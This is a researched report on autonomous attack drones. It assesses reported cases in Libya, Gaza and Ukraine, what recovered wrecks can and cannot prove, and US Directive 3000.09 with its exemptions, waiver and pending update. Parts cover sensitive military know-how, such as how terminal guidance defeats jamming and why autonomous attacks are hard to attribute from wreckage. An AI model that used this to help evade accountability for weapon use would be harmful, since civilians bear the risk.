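Scharre's chicken wire is a reasonable defence because a barrier works whether or not the drone has a pilot. It can protect a window or the entrance to a command post. But people gather in streets, stations and playgrounds, and few would accept living behind nets. Russell told Crowder that defensive drones would have to be in position almost everywhere an attack might come. The same is true of lasers and microwave weapons. Scharre's argument is therefore more convincing for parliaments and military bases, which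 guards can surround with several layers of defence, while Russell's is more convincing for ordinary buildings.

The Pentagon's recent measures mostly concern the protected sites. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a task force, JIATF-401, to defend against small drones. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, the task force in January 2026 gave commanders of bases in the United States wider authority to respond to drones. It adopted standard testing guidelines in March and published a handbook in July.

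On 28 September Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone equipment. Officials have to set up a single process within 30 days, meant to clear tested systems for use in days or weeks. They should complete legal reviews of weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and may not repeat another service's safety review unless something important has changed. If tests show a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant temporary approval while the remaining paperwork is finished.

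Hegseth issued a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the task force. The corrections mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews. The order addresses a real problem, since a jammer can't protect anyone until its use is approved, but it also pressures reviewers to give approval. Hegseth did not change the rules on when troops may use the equipment.

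Faster defences also leave people less time to decide. If dozens of drones approach a base together, a crew may not be able to approve each shot. US policy already allows for this by exempting supervised defensive weapons that target only equipment. Shooting down a drone without human approval is easier to justify than attacking a person that way, but the defender still has to be sure the aircraft is hostile and that the wreckage will not fall on a crowd.

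## Where autonomous attack has been reported in war

Reports of drones attacking with little or no human direction have come from Libya, Gaza and especially Ukraine. There is usually good evidence that an army had the drones, but much less evidence about whether a person or a machine chose the targets.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. UN (2021), a report by the experts who monitor the arms embargo on Libya, states that piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter that attacks by diving into its target. The report states that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to their operators, and calls this capability "fire, forget and find".

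The "or" in this wording means that a pilot may have directed any particular attack. A drone with terminal guidance can also finish an attack without a link to its operator once a person has picked the target, although the word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for targets itself. The experts gave sources for the date of the offensive and for a Turkish jamming system, but not for the sentence about attacking without a link. Their task was to trace illegal arms shipments, and they did not need to know who had chosen the Kargu-2's targets to list it as a Turkish breach of the embargo.

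It is unclear whether the Kargu-2 killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) noted that the experts implied deaths without stating them, and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) made much the same point. The Verge, in an article reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. In the original text, the phrase comes straight after a mention of Haftar's air-defence systems and seems to refer to them.

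The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Just Security reports the company's position that a human operator carries out precision strikes from start to finish. STM has an obvious interest in this denial, but it also had one in the bolder claims that, according to Russell, it once made in its advertising. Kallenborn, quoted by Axios, wrote that such an attack would be "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". He was right to put it conditionally, because the public evidence does not establish whether a person or the drone chose the targets.

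### The swarm over Gaza

In the summer of 2021 *New Scientist* reported that the Israeli army had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza that May to locate, identify and attack Hamas fighters. It was thought to be the first use of a swarm in combat. But in Viveros Álvarez's account, the attacks came from missile units on the ground.

If her account is right, the swarm automated the search but not the attack. Soldiers could check each target before firing, but the public accounts do not establish whether they did, or how large a part software played in picking out the fighters. Gaza is therefore evidence that armies use swarms in war, but not that a swarm has attacked people without human approval.

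### How jamming led to terminal guidance

Ukraine's drones have become more autonomous mainly because their pilots kept losing contact with them. Kateryna Bondar explains why in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot often loses contact with the drone just before it reaches its target. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings can block the signal.

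The picture can also reach the pilot two to three seconds late. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by the picture aims at a place the lorry has already left.

With terminal guidance, the pilot makes the last human decision before the jamming starts, by marking the target on the screen. The drone can then carry on without a link, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

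VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the border village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone crew seemed to be hiding in abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots had already tried and failed because jamming brought their drones down. A third, known as Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera image with a digital map, and Lipa handed control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact as it neared the ground, but video from a second drone showed that it still hit the outer wall. A person had chosen the target, but the Ukrainian crew could not see who was behind the wall, and nobody knew whether the attack had injured anyone.

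According to CSIS, recognition software used to work at about 300 metres and now works at an average of about a kilometre in combat. The longer range increases the time during which nobody may be able to stop the attack. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cover 300 metres and 50 seconds to cover a kilometre.

Armies can also counter jamming while keeping the pilot in control, by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries video and commands without a radio signal. Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that somebody could cut it. The cable's weight also shortens the flight. Terminal guidance avoids both problems, which helps explain why armies accept the loss of control.

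Russia uses the same method. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar's April 2026 study for CSIS, describes the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 times in September 2025. Once the operator has locked onto a target, the software follows a moving object that contrasts with its background. It does not identify whether the object is a tank or a bus. News reports that call such a weapon an "AI drone" are accurate, but a person selects every target.

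### The claimed hit rates

CSIS gives the figures that most later reports repeat. Front-line operators told Bondar that most missions with small piloted drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. With autonomous navigation in the final approach, the study puts success at around 70 to 80 per cent. If each drone has a probability p of success, an army needs on average 1/p drones for each hit:

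| Drone and pilot | Claimed success rate | Average number of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted throughout, most missions | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Piloted throughout, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

These averages fit the study's own estimate that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

The improvement is probably real, because many of the failures come from jamming or pilot error and the software reduces both kinds. Its size is less certain, because the figures come from interviews rather than a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. If the figure without the software includes every launch and the figure with it includes only drones that got close enough to lock on, the comparison overstates the improvement.

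Much of the gain also comes from improving the performance of ordinary pilots. According to the study, terminal guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but the improvement is closer to twofold when compared with a highly skilled pilot. A hit also need not be exact. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which is accurate enough for a tank or a trench but could endanger people in a house beside the trench.

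Claims about moving targets conflict. Manufacturers told CSIS that one widely used system, the VGI-9, can hit targets travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving lorries. The two accounts may concern different systems, or one may describe a product's best performance and the other its usual performance.

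People had already chosen the targets, so none of these percentages shows that a drone searching alone would be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Few drones had the software at first. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the armed forces wanted at least half the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. The Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, according to its maker's documents, but VTC News adds that drones under full human control still caused most casualties.

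### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with quadcopters smuggled close to them in lorries. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 had been hit, and about 10 of those destroyed. President Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones and as many pilots.

People chose the targets, at least in broad terms. Just Security reports that operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while software on each drone could identify and prioritise targets and adjust the flight path after the signal failed. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian news report based on one by Business Insider, gives Ukraine's own account, in which some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Their warheads activated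 automatically when the drones detected their targets.

How autonomous those drones were depends on what they could attack after losing contact. If a drone could hit only the bomber its pilot had picked, it was semi-autonomous under the US definition. If it could switch to another bomber in the same row, it might still qualify, because the operator had selected a specific group of aircraft. A drone that could attack any military aircraft it recognised would have been selecting its own target. The public accounts do not describe which targets the drones were allowed to attack after losing contact.

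The targets were also unusually easy to recognize, since bombers on a runway are large, stationary and distinctive. Success in recognizing them gives little reason to trust the same software to identify people in a street.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a fixed-wing loitering munition that Russia began using in February 2025, provides the strongest public evidence of drones choosing their own targets in Ukraine. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency had examined the drone's parts, including a computer built around a Jetson Orin, a module from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software.

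Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the drone's camera and computer could help it navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Their presence therefore does not prove that the drone can also pick targets, which depends on how well Russia has trained its software.

According to CSIS, drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have stayed in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have approved or stopped their attacks in flight. This makes the later drones stronger evidence of autonomous attack. Their software reportedly includes YOLOv5, an older detector from the same family as the one Venkat and Anjali tested on people in the mountains.

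A drone without a modem might fly to a preset location and explode there, like those that attacked Russian bases in Syria in 2018. If such a drone hits something that was not there at launch, such as a passing car, the most likely explanation is that its onboard software selected the target. An investigator would therefore need to match a wreck without a modem to a specific attack on such a target.

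The best-known incident does not quite meet that test. CSIS describes a group of seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. This suggests that software selected the target, but an operator could also have seen the vehicles and redirected the group. The incident happened before Ukraine recovered the versions without modems, and the wrecks from the following two months still had modems. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) lists an attack on a market that injured people, but it relies on press reports and adds no separate evidence about who chose the target.

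Claims that V2Us form a swarm are weaker still. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia had used them in groups of two to about six. The suggestion that they worked together came from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, and the intelligence agency did not address it. CSIS adds that the drones have painted wing markings and may recognise one another by sight, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Drones need only flocking rules to fly in formation, and even to close up after a loss, so this behaviour does not establish that they divided targets among themselves.

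CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, which seems fair as long as the "likely" is kept. Most of the physical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in showing that Russian weapons are indiscriminate and full of Western parts. However, falsely reporting that a drone had no modem would be risky, because foreign specialists may ask to examine the wrecks.

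### Ukraine's drones in 2026 and the "Terminator" test

Most of the autonomous features Ukraine is known to have fielded in 2026 extend terminal guidance. UNIAN reports that the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone from Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive can point the antenna away from the satellite, so the drone may lose contact even without jamming. The operator locks the target first, and the Hornet finishes the attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that some systems could also fly a route by themselves by matching camera images with satellite maps, but that all systems then on the battlefield still had a human in the loop to a considerable degree.

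The same report mentions the LITAVR drone. Ukraine's defence ministry says its guidance "identifies the target" and steers the drone until impact. "Identifies" could mean that the software finds a target nobody has chosen, or only that it recognises the one the operator marked.

An attack without soldiers is also easy to mistake for one without human control. In 2026, Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a position without infantry, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. In a similar attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, people operated the machines by remote control.

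A much stronger claim came in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters reportedly flew to the front, switched to a "Terminator mode", cut their links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If he is right, the drones chose their victims within an area selected by people, which makes this an autonomous attack under any of the usual definitions.

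The evidence for the test is thin. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and benefits if people believe Ukrainian ones are this capable. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Smith reports in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that there was no video feed once the mode was on, so a recording from the drones is unlikely to settle what happened. Сизов (2026) reports in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* that the developers spoke of destroyed vehicles and dead Russians in the area afterwards, but artillery or piloted drones could have left the same scene at Chasiv Yar.

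The accounts are also hard to reconcile. Сизов's article places the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but Russia was the side attacking around Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. In March 2025, months after the supposed test, Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine's battlefield had no "killer robots", at least not yet. She could easily have missed a small secret trial in her interviews, but she was less likely to miss routine use.

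The technical claim is still plausible. Ten drones released over a stretch of front where everyone is presumed hostile would not need to be very good at telling people apart. The company behind ZIR, a recognition kit that fits on many Ukrainian drones, told CSIS that it was working towards a drone that could fly, detect and attack independently. Its software already distinguished infantry, civilian cars and tanks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, treated both armies' drones as early steps towards full autonomy.

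Reports on the 2026 war in Iran in Small Wars Journal and Just Security describe AI software that helps officers find and rank targets, not drones that select and attack them on their own.

### What a wreck can prove

Investigators who recover an attack drone can learn much about what it could do, but they can rarely tell which mode its crew had chosen.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
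|---|---|---|
| A powerful onboard computer | The drone could run image recognition | Whether it did |
| Recognition software | Which kinds of object the drone could detect | Whether it could attack them without approval |
| No radio or modem | Nobody could intervene during the flight | Whether a person had set the target before launch |
| Video of the final approach | How the drone moved and what it hit | Whether a pilot or software was steering |
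| The crew's or maker's account | Which mode they say was on | Whether they are telling the truth |

Analysts often have evidence only of what a weapon could do. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson computer in a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and believed that it enabled target recognition and terminal guidance. That is a reasonable guess about the drone's capability, but it doesn't establish how the drone found its target on that flight.

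The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, shows why video can mislead. Its maker credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, apparently using advanced guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator has said that he can switch on an AI feature for the final approach. The drone destroys itself in the attack, and the fragments would look much the same whether or not he used the feature.

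The drone's memory could settle some cases if it survived and investigators could read it. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it, and the encryption would also stop a war crimes investigator from reading it. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video. The army that launched the weapon may be the only one that knows its settings, and it has reason to keep them secret if the attack killed civilians.

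Interested parties may overstate or understate a weapon's autonomy. A manufacturer may exaggerate it to sell drones, then deny it after a scandal. An army may want the enemy to fear its weapons while assuring diplomats that people control them. A claim or denial of autonomous attack is therefore weak evidence unless physical evidence supports it.

The cases show that both sides in Ukraine regularly use terminal guidance in combat, with people choosing the targets. They also make it likely that Russia has sent out V2Us to choose targets without any possibility of human intervention. The Libyan and Chasiv Yar claims may be true, but nobody has produced evidence that would distinguish those attacks from ones with a person in the loop. No public evidence confirms that a swarm has divided human targets among its drones and killed them without approval. Such an attack is closer to being possible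 than the gaps in the evidence might suggest, since Ukrainian drones already combine software that detects people with software that can finish an attack alone. Linking the two so that detected people become targets requires little new hardware, and an outsider examining the wreck might never know they had been linked.

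## What stated government policies require

The most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. It sets conditions for designing, testing and approving these weapons. It does not ban them or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. At a briefing on the 2023 version, Horowitz told journalists that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

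The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, because its rules require it to reissue, update or cancel every directive within ten years. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Neither version covers mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones, and neither binds anyone outside the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch points out that this leaves out police, border forces and the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

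### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require weapons to be designed so that the people who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This requirement covers the use of force as a whole rather than each target, so a commander can exercise the judgment before launch by choosing the weapon, the area, the time and the type of target. The policy does not use the phrase "human in the loop".

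The directive has no test for what level of human judgment is appropriate. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is, where it operates and how it might fail. Some flexibility makes sense, since the crew of a ship under missile attack cannot approve every shot, while an operator watching a man in a street usually has time to look again. But a standard this flexible is hard to breach, because officials who approve a weapon can call whatever level of judgment it allows appropriate, and outsiders have no benchmark to compare it with.

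The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to stop. Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and know how to switch its functions on and off.

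### Testing

The armed services must test each weapon under realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures such as decoys. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". This is especially relevant to swarms, because drones that work well alone may interfere with one another in a group. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI software with new data. Any change to the weapon after the first round of operational tests requires more testing to check that it has not weakened the safety features.

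The tests are supposed to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It doesn't specify whether, for example, a hundred trials without a failure would be enough to field a weapon. The Pentagon's research chief is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking.

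An October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that Pentagon teams may not always carry out duties like these. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

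The survey does not establish that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. It covered ten of more than 300 projects, not all of them weapons and some at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, which is less binding than a directive. But the directive also relies on monitoring weapons after they enter service, and that monitoring will not work if nobody knows who is supposed to do it.

### Senior review and its exemptions

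The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into certain exempt categories. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer, take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second.

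At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that realistic tests are planned. They also require a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they check the test results, training and controls, and require a completed legal review.

The exemptions depend on what a weapon does and whom or what it attacks. Applied to some examples, the 2023 rules work like this:

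| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that can attack only targets an operator has selected | Not required |
| Gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, with an operator supervising | Not required |
| Gun that shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed vessel, with an operator supervising | Not required |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to jam | Not required |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for any enemy tank | Required |
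| Micro drones that search a building and choose which people to attack | Required |

The third row was added in 2023. The 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons covered only those protecting crewed bases, ships and vehicles. The 2023 version extended it to weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, and to networked weapons that defend a base from another location. Neither version exempts supervised weapons that select people as targets.

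The last row matters most for the threat of swarms inside buildings. The directive would let the US military build such drones if three senior officials approved them twice. If an operator selected every person the drones attacked, and the drones had no mode for choosing targets themselves, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need their approval.

A new version of an approved weapon needs another review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. For example, an army would need another review before using a swarm approved for attacking tanks in a desert to attack people in a town.

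However, the first review is required only before formal development, which for most weapons begins after the preliminary design review. Laboratory research and early prototypes can go ahead without the first review. Horowitz told journalists that the directive does not cover science and technology research. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a unit can try out a prototype before the second review.

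It is unclear how often the reviews happen. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Asked again in January 2023, an unnamed official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions before 2019, or officials had interpreted the exemptions broadly. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* describes the Department of Defense's commitment to being "a transparent global leader". The department published the directive, which was more than most governments had done, but the public still cannot see how officials apply it.

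### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The text does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it.

The waiver became easier to request in 2023. The Department of Defense's original text listed three officials joined by "and", which suggests that they had to ask together. The current text lists four joined by "or", so any one of them can ask.

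The 2012 waiver explicitly left the legal review in place. The 2023 version drops those words, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The waiver does not cover that paragraph or the testing rules. On paper, a weapon granted a waiver still needs legal review and testing, but it can skip the review by senior officials who are not responsible for building it. That review would be most useful when a weapon is being rushed.

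### A deleted rule about lost links

The 2012 directive also required that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft must not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits the sentence containing this rule, which bears directly on drones under jamming.

Suppose a pilot marks a lorry, jamming cuts the link and the lorry disappears behind a barn. The old rule required designers to ensure that the drone would not choose another lorry. Under the current text, a drone able to do that would have an autonomous mode, and any weapon with such a mode needs the senior review unless another exemption applies. The deletion may therefore have changed little for an honest designer. But the old rule set a design requirement, while the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on which targets it is "intended"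 to engage, and intentions are harder to test than a drone's response to a cut link.

### The tank formation that scattered

Whether a swarm needs senior review can depend on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank. In Just Security's example, a commander launches a swarm at a group of tanks, which scatter before it arrives. The commander clearly selected a group at launch, but it is less clear whether the swarm is still attacking that group when it finds a single tank under some trees.

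If a reconnaissance drone kept each tank in view throughout, the answer is fairly easy. If the operator selected ten tanks, for example, the swarm can attack those same ten wherever they have gone, even though the formation has dissolved.

If nobody tracked them, the swarm has to rely on the chance that a tank in the area belongs to the formation. Suppose the ten tanks can scatter at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, and other enemy tanks are spread evenly over the countryside, averaging ten in every 314 square kilometres. The swarm searches the whole circle that the formation could have reached. The expected share of tanks there that belong to the formation is then roughly

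share = 10 / (10 + dπr²)

where r is the distance a tank could have travelled and d is the number of other tanks per square kilometre.

| Delay | Distance a tank could travel | Area to search | Other tanks expected | Share from the formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 km | 3 km² | 0.1 | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 0.6 | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 2.5 | 80% |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 10 | 50% |

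These figures are invented, but the pattern holds widely because the area grows with the square of the delay. After two minutes, almost every tank the swarm finds is one the commander selected, but after 20 minutes only half are, and the swarm is in effect searching for a type of target.

A commander might argue that the directive's allowance for fire-and-forget missiles also covers a swarm confined to one valley, because the swarm is just as likely to find only the selected tanks. That seems reasonable after a two-minute delay. It is a poor argument after 20 minutes, because a missile's seeker switches on briefly near an expected target, while a swarm can keep searching until it finds something that fits the target description.

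The rule about time and area gives a more practical answer. The commander meant to destroy a formation at a known place. If the formation has gone when the swarm arrives, the swarm can no longer carry out the attack as intended, so it should stop or ask an operator to select the targets again. A commander could avoid this by defining the mission from the start as destroying any tanks in the valley. But the operator would then be choosing a type of target, which would make the swarm an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval.

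Attacking the wrong enemy tank would not necessarily be unlawful, since enemy tanks are normally lawful targets, but the commander would still have broken the directive by autonomously using a weapon approved only as semi-autonomous. The problem is worse with people, because a wrong match could kill a civilian. This could happen if an operator selects four fighters seen entering a house and the drones find seven people inside. The directive's examples of target groups are all aircraft, tanks or ships, and it does not explain how the idea applies to people.

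### Criticism and Horowitz's answer

Human Rights Watch wants the United States to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any that operate without meaningful human control. The 2023 directive allows such weapons if senior officials approve them. The group's main objections are that the directive bans nothing, leaves "appropriate" undefined and lets the deputy secretary waive its most important check, the review by senior officials.

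Human Rights Watch also objects to changes in the wording, but its case is mixed. The original aimed to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to keep failures to a minimum, while the new version requires "sufficient confidence" that they are. That is weaker but more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. The group is also troubled that the new version drops several uses of the word "control". But the passage it quotes was about outsiders taking control of a weapon, and the 2023 text still requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties.

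Human Rights Watch's concern about the new definition of "unintended engagements" is less convincing. The old definition covered force that damaged people or objects nobody meant to target, while the new one covers force used against them. Human Rights Watch fears that a weapon could now damage civilian infrastructure without this counting as a failure. But the new definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, which would cover serious cases of this kind.

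Horowitz has answered such criticism in general terms. He told Schneider that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, and that what keeps people involved on the battlefield "actually has nothing to do with" it. Human involvement is instead required by separate Pentagon policy on the use of force, which is tied to US treaty obligations. He also argued that commanders have a strong incentive to demand reliable weapons because their lives may depend on them.

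Horowitz is right that critics sometimes expect the directive to cover matters that other rules govern. He overstates the separation a little, since the directive also requires commanders to use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. More seriously, the law of war does not expressly require a person to approve each attack either. It makes people responsible for the force they use, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chose its own target. Horowitz's answer therefore explains who is accountable, but it does not establish the requirement for a human in the loop that many people believe the directive contains.

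The argument that militaries have an incentive to use reliable weapons is only partly reassuring. Soldiers want a weapon that hits the enemy and does not turn on them. A weapon that meets both requirements but sometimes kills civilians may seem reliable enough to the unit using it, so commanders' incentives protect their own troops better than they protect civilians.

### The update ordered in 2026

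In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year so that the rules keep up with AI. No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December, and the 2023 version is still the latest one known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the text without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so even a published update might not contain everything.

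The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not tell the Pentagon to keep, drop or define "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. This would be hard to do with a drone that cuts its radio link in flight, so a strict reading could restrict some autonomous weapons. But the memorandum also orders officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and someone who wants to deploy a weapon quickly could see the senior review as one of those barriers.

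On 30 September US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to have "service-like authorities", including powers over acquisition.

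Letting the new command buy its own drones would create a gap in the present directive. The directive makes the military services, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, responsible for designing and testing weapons properly. The new command's weapons would still need senior review, because the directive applies to the whole department. But unless the update adds the new command to that list, the rules would not clearly make it responsible for testing the drones it buys.

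### What officials promise in public

Pentagon officials' public assurances go further than the written rule. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said in a statement quoted by NDTV that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

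The first statement could truthfully describe current practice, but the word "critical" lets the Pentagon decide which decisions count. The claim about selecting targets is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, which selects and shoots down missiles by itself, unless "AI technologies" excludes older software with fixed rules.

A description of current practice does not limit what a government may do later. The directive already allows the Pentagon to field an autonomous weapon with the proper approvals. The Pentagon's unpublished April 2026 targeting doctrine raises the possibility that the speed of future wars will require "completely autonomous systems".

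Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It says that no known reports contradict this, but that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed it. The directive itself does not support this interpretation, since it sets out how officials can approve such weapons. The lack of reports is better evidence, but the reviews are secret, so an approval might go unreported. Some projects could lead to such weapons, including one to build autonomous armed jet skis.

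### What other governments have said

Most other governments have published far less detail, and their promises often depend on a single phrase.

| Government or body | Stated position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets (2022) | Whether setting limits before launch is enough |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons, but weapons with some autonomy are acceptable under human command (2021) | How much a weapon can decide before it counts as fully autonomous |
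| Israel | Human judgment will always be part of the process | At which stage a person exercises it |
| NATO | Members will use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" (2021) | What a person must approve; members keep their own weapons policies |
| China | Supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons (2018) | Most real weapons, because its definition is so narrow |
| Russia | People should keep control, but each state decides how | Almost everything |

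The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares three phrases used among Australia's coalition partners and treats them as resting on the same body of law. The allies do share general legal duties, but the phrases can still differ in meaning, so two allied commanders could apply different tests to the same drone.

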